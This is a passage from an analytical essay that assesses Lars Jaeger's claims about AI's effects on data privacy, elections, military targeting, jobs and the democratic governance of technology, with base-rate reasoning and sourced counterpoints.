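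Schätzing was more balanced than Jaeger's review suggests. In an interview with the magazine *Stern*, summarized by DW, he said that AI could improve our lives enormously but could also lead to irreversible disasters. Jaeger repeats only the warning. When he explains many-worlds, he makes good use of an implausible thriller by taking an idea that has caught readers' attention and telling them which part is sound, and he could have done the same for superintelligence.

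## Data, jobs and political power

Most of the harms that Jaeger expected from AI come from companies, campaigns and governments that use weak AI for their own ends, and do not require a superintelligence. At the end of the Go essay, he argues that people leave large trails of data and that AI algorithms make these trails readable. In his view, this gives the owners of the algorithms, "the Googles and Facebooks of this world", unprecedented power. They can recognize and perhaps manipulate what people do and think, and sooner or later they might even identify political events before they happen.

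The Go essay gives almost no evidence for this. Jaeger gives more in *Dressage of the democratic will*, a spring 2018 essay about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook data to target voters. "Dressage" is a clumsy translation of *Dressur*, the German word for training animals in general, including circus animals. *Supermacht Wissenschaft* has a section headed "Dressur des demokratischen Willens". Jaeger points out that the book described the company's methods in August 2017, months before the scandal, and his complaint about slow newspapers is fair on this subject.

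### What Facebook Likes reveal

The best-supported claim is that algorithms can read people's data. Jaeger reports that Michal Kosinski, a specialist in psychological measurement, built an algorithm that used people's Facebook Likes. From an average of 68 Likes, it predicted skin colour with 95% accuracy, sexual orientation with 88% and political orientation with 85%. Kosinski also claimed that it needed 10 Likes to judge someone's character better than a colleague could, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat the parents and 300 to beat a spouse.

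Jaeger adds that with even more Likes, the algorithm can judge people better than they judge themselves. That depends on what researchers check it against. If they use a questionnaire that people filled in about themselves, the algorithm can at best match their self-assessment. It could only do better at predicting something else, such as their later health.

Even with 88% accuracy, the algorithm could be wrong about most of the men it labels as gay. Suppose it is right about 88% of gay men and 88% of straight men, and that 50 men in a group of 1,000 are gay. It would correctly label 44 of them as gay, but it would also label 114 straight men as gay, so nearly three-quarters of those labels would be wrong. The labels would still be useful to an advertiser, because 28% of the men labelled gay would be gay, compared with 5% of men chosen at random, but it would be disastrous if a government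 used them to punish people.

Predicting political events is a much bigger step, and Jaeger gives no evidence that it can be done. Errors in millions of individual predictions cancel out only if they are independent. When a late scandal moves many voters in the same direction, the errors add up. Jaeger had spent years working on chaotic systems, but he doesn't explain why politics should be easier to forecast than those systems.

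### From knowing voters to moving them

Jaeger writes that it is "only a short way" from knowing a personality to influencing behaviour, including votes. His main evidence is that Facebook earns tens of billions of dollars from personal advertising, which he argues it could not do if people were immune to it. But advertisers also pay to reach people who were going to buy anyway, and those sales show only that Facebook predicted behaviour. It is also easier to persuade someone to try a different brand of shoes than to change party.

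On elections, Jaeger relies partly on Cambridge Analytica's own boasts. The company said that it held four to five thousand data points on each of about 220 million Americans and had influenced 44 American elections in 2014. A firm that sells influence has an obvious reason to exaggerate it. The company did collect extensive data on voters. Scientific American's *Cambridge Analytica and Online Manipulation* reports that it used an intermediary app to harvest more than 50 million raw profiles, but this doesn't show how many voters it persuaded.

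Jaeger describes how the 2016 campaign against Hillary Clinton used this kind of targeting. Likely Clinton voters, such as African Americans, young women and sceptical liberals, received masses of damaging stories meant to keep them from voting. Automated accounts called bots spread false stories, such as one that the Pope supported Donald Trump. Jaeger concludes that the measures "proved successful", because rural turnout rose, African American turnout fell and a third of Latinos chose Trump. But these changes could have had other causes, such as Barack Obama no longer being on the ballot. The Latino vote hardly changed. Exit polls gave Trump a little under 30%, about the same as Mitt Romney in 2012.

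Emmer, a communication researcher, gave a more cautious account in a statement to the German parliament. Fake accounts and purchased Likes can push a topic to the top of the political debate and so affect election results, though only within certain limits. Because this works by changing what people talk about, it doesn't require an algorithm that profiles each voter's character. In a close election, even a limited effect could be enough to change the result.

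Jaeger also reports an experiment by the computer scientist Kave Salamatian on how social media lead people towards extremism. Student employees used a set of dummy Facebook profiles to like harmless items for three days. Salamatian then had the accounts automatically accept every friend request and like every suggestion. After three more days, ten of the accounts were in direct contact with the terrorist organization IS. This is disturbing evidence about what the platform offered, but few real users accept everything. Jaeger also doesn't say how many accounts there were, so readers can't calculate what proportion made contact.

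Jaeger's worry about bots still looks justified. He mentions "Hispanic bots" that posed as a Latino majority supporting Trump. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst warn of a more capable version, in which many AI-driven accounts coordinate with one another. They describe such a swarm as "less like a megaphone and more like a coordinated social organism". A swarm that can fake a majority could do what Jaeger feared without psychological profiles, by misleading people about what their neighbours think. This is still a forecast, as was Jaeger's suggestion that Google could stop a presidential candidate by changing its search algorithm.

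### The NSA's scores in Pakistan

The Go essay's last example is about war. Jaeger expects future weapons to rely heavily on AI. He says the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, has already scored tens of millions of people in Pakistan on how likely they are to be planning a terrorist attack. He adds that these scores led to the deaths of 2,500 to 4,000 people, apparently including Osama bin Laden.

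Jaeger gives no source, so the figures are best treated as unconfirmed. His sentence also combines several separate claims. The NSA could have scored people without anyone using the scores to choose targets, and American forces could have killed thousands of people in Pakistan after identifying them in other ways. A range as wide as 2,500 to 4,000 looks like an outside estimate of total deaths, which could not show how the United States chose each target.

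Jaeger's claim about bin Laden is almost certainly wrong. American special forces killed him in May 2011 in a raid on a house in Abbottabad, after the CIA had traced one of his couriers there. Such a score is meant to identify unknown suspects, but bin Laden had been the most wanted man in the world for a decade. Data analysis may have helped in the search for the courier, but Jaeger describes a different use.

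His underlying worry is still sound, because the problem with the Facebook predictions gets worse when the people sought are rare. If a system scores 50 million people, of whom 5,000 are planning attacks, it could find all 5,000 and wrongly flag only one in every thousand of the others, yet still flag about 50,000 innocent people, ten for every terrorist. Outsiders would also struggle to discover the error rate. In a passage on gene editing in *Supermacht Wissenschaft*, Jaeger remarks that the public can hardly control military research, unlike civilian science, and this applies equally to secret targeting systems.

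The example is about people using software to select other people, not about weapons that choose their own targets. Such weapons raise the further question of whether a human has to approve each attack. The book may discuss that question elsewhere, since its chapter on the dangers of progress has a section on the wars of the future and another called "Death by Algorithm".

### Jobs and the smart factory

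The first chapter of *Supermacht Wissenschaft* surveys fourteen key technologies, with AI fourth and "Industry 4.0" fifth. On AI, Jaeger predicts that computers will stop being limited to the one purpose they were built for, and language models have since proved him right. He also repeats the mathematician Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. Jaeger puts the date at 2023 and thinks the world is well on the way. In 2023, chatbots could write and program passably but were far from surpassing people in virtually all fields.

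Industry 4.0 is a German name for factories in which machines and workpieces communicate over the internet and organize production without a person or central computer coordinating them. Jaeger counts three earlier industrial revolutions: machine production from about 1800, the assembly line from the late nineteenth century and computer automation from about 1970. In one of his examples, the carmaker Tesla learned from its cars' data that Swiss customers had trouble with hill starts in snow, so it wrote a software update and sent it overnight to all its cars worldwide.

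The chapter has only one sentence on jobs, which says that some occupations are emerging while others disappear completely. It names no occupations, gives no numbers and refers the reader to later chapters. None of Jaeger's known essays is mainly about automation. His 2019 book *Mehr Zukunft wagen!* ("Dare more future!") may say which jobs he thought were at risk and what he proposed to do about them.

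Employment statistics can neither confirm nor refute such a general claim, because almost every new technology creates some occupations and destroys others. The dispute is about whether AI will create more jobs than it destroys. Suppose new machines let each worker in a car factory make twice as many cars. The factory needs half as many workers if sales stay the same, but all of them if lower prices double its sales. With AI, higher sales might not preserve those jobs if machines also did the additional work.

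Elon Musk predicted roughly this in 2023, when he said there would "come a point where no job is needed". Avenir Suisse's *What will AI mean for the labor market* quotes him and points out that the fear is old. Since the 1960s, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* has run at least four covers about automation putting people out of work, the most recent about AI. Earlier false alarms are a reason for caution about the latest warning, but they don't settle whether AI can take over the new jobs as well as the old ones.

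In the book's foreword, Jaeger lists less work among the benefits of a well-managed future, together with less illness, more happiness and more meaning. People who live on wages would benefit from less work only if they had another source of income. The manifesto at the end of the book has a section on new economic structures and social systems, so Jaeger evidently saw that the economy would have to change too.

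### Who should decide

In the essay on the "Silicon Valley Dream", Jaeger argues that the free market cannot adequately control new technologies, and he gives five reasons. The last column of the table adds a familiar kind of remedy for each, but the essay doesn't propose any of them.

| Jaeger's reason | What he means by it | A familiar remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive biases | Interests and ideologies accompany every new technology | Disclosure of who pays for research and campaigns |
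| Information asymmetries | Hardly anyone can assess the effects of AI or gene editing | Independent testing |
| Externalities | Investors take the profits while society bears the risks | Liability for damage |
| Rent seeking | Lobbyists block rules, for example on online privacy | Limits on lobbying |
| Unequal ownership | The winner takes the whole market and becomes a monopoly | Competition law |

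The third and fifth reasons are the strongest. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, so a better rival can fail because people already use the established one. But the essay's opening story counts against a general distrust of markets. It describes how a biologist and an investor founded Genentech in 1976 and had genetically engineered insulin on sale six years later.

Jaeger writes that leaving the decision to companies would "set a fox to keep the geese". He wants a democratic process instead, but some of his five reasons also apply to governments. If even experts cannot assess the effects of AI, voters and ministers will find it difficult too. Lobbyists who can block a law can also help to write one. Governments also misuse data. Jaeger's examples include the NSA, the Nazis' use of radio for propaganda and Palantir, a company part-owned by the investor Peter Thiel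 that helps state authorities process data about their citizens. Democratic control of AI would therefore need courts or independent regulators that can restrain the state as well as companies.

Jaeger's post on the German government's AI plans is almost certainly about the key points of July 2018, because it appears in the blog's archive before the full strategy came out that November. In them, the German Federal Government (2018) aimed to make "AI made in Germany" a globally recognized quality mark and planned new research centres, additional professorships and an agency for breakthrough innovations. According to the government, the labour minister, Hubertus Heil, wanted to invest as much in workers' skills as in technology and called for people and machines to cooperate rather than compete.

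The German Federal Government's *AI* (2018) announced about three billion euros for the November strategy by 2025, mainly for research, and the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* records another two billion in June 2020. One of the strategy's three goals was to anchor AI in society through broad public dialogue and "active political steering".

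Jaeger had a similar goal. The manifesto in *Supermacht Wissenschaft* begins with everyone's right and duty to have a say, and in the chapter before it he calls for a great public conversation about technology. In the Silicon Valley essay, though, he complains that Europeans are still discussing Industry 4.0, a term he credits to the German government, while Americans build a new world. He therefore wanted Europe to debate technology more widely and also to catch up faster, aims that can conflict because public debate takes time.

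Jaeger says very little about specific laws. In the essay on Cambridge Analytica, he calls for a broad political reaction and ends with an appeal by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz for legislation to "preserve freedom, privacy and the greater good". Jaeger doesn't mention that the European Union had already passed such a law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, within weeks of the essay. It gives special protection to data about political opinions, health and sexual orientation, which are among the traits that Kosinski and Horvitz had shown algorithms could infer.
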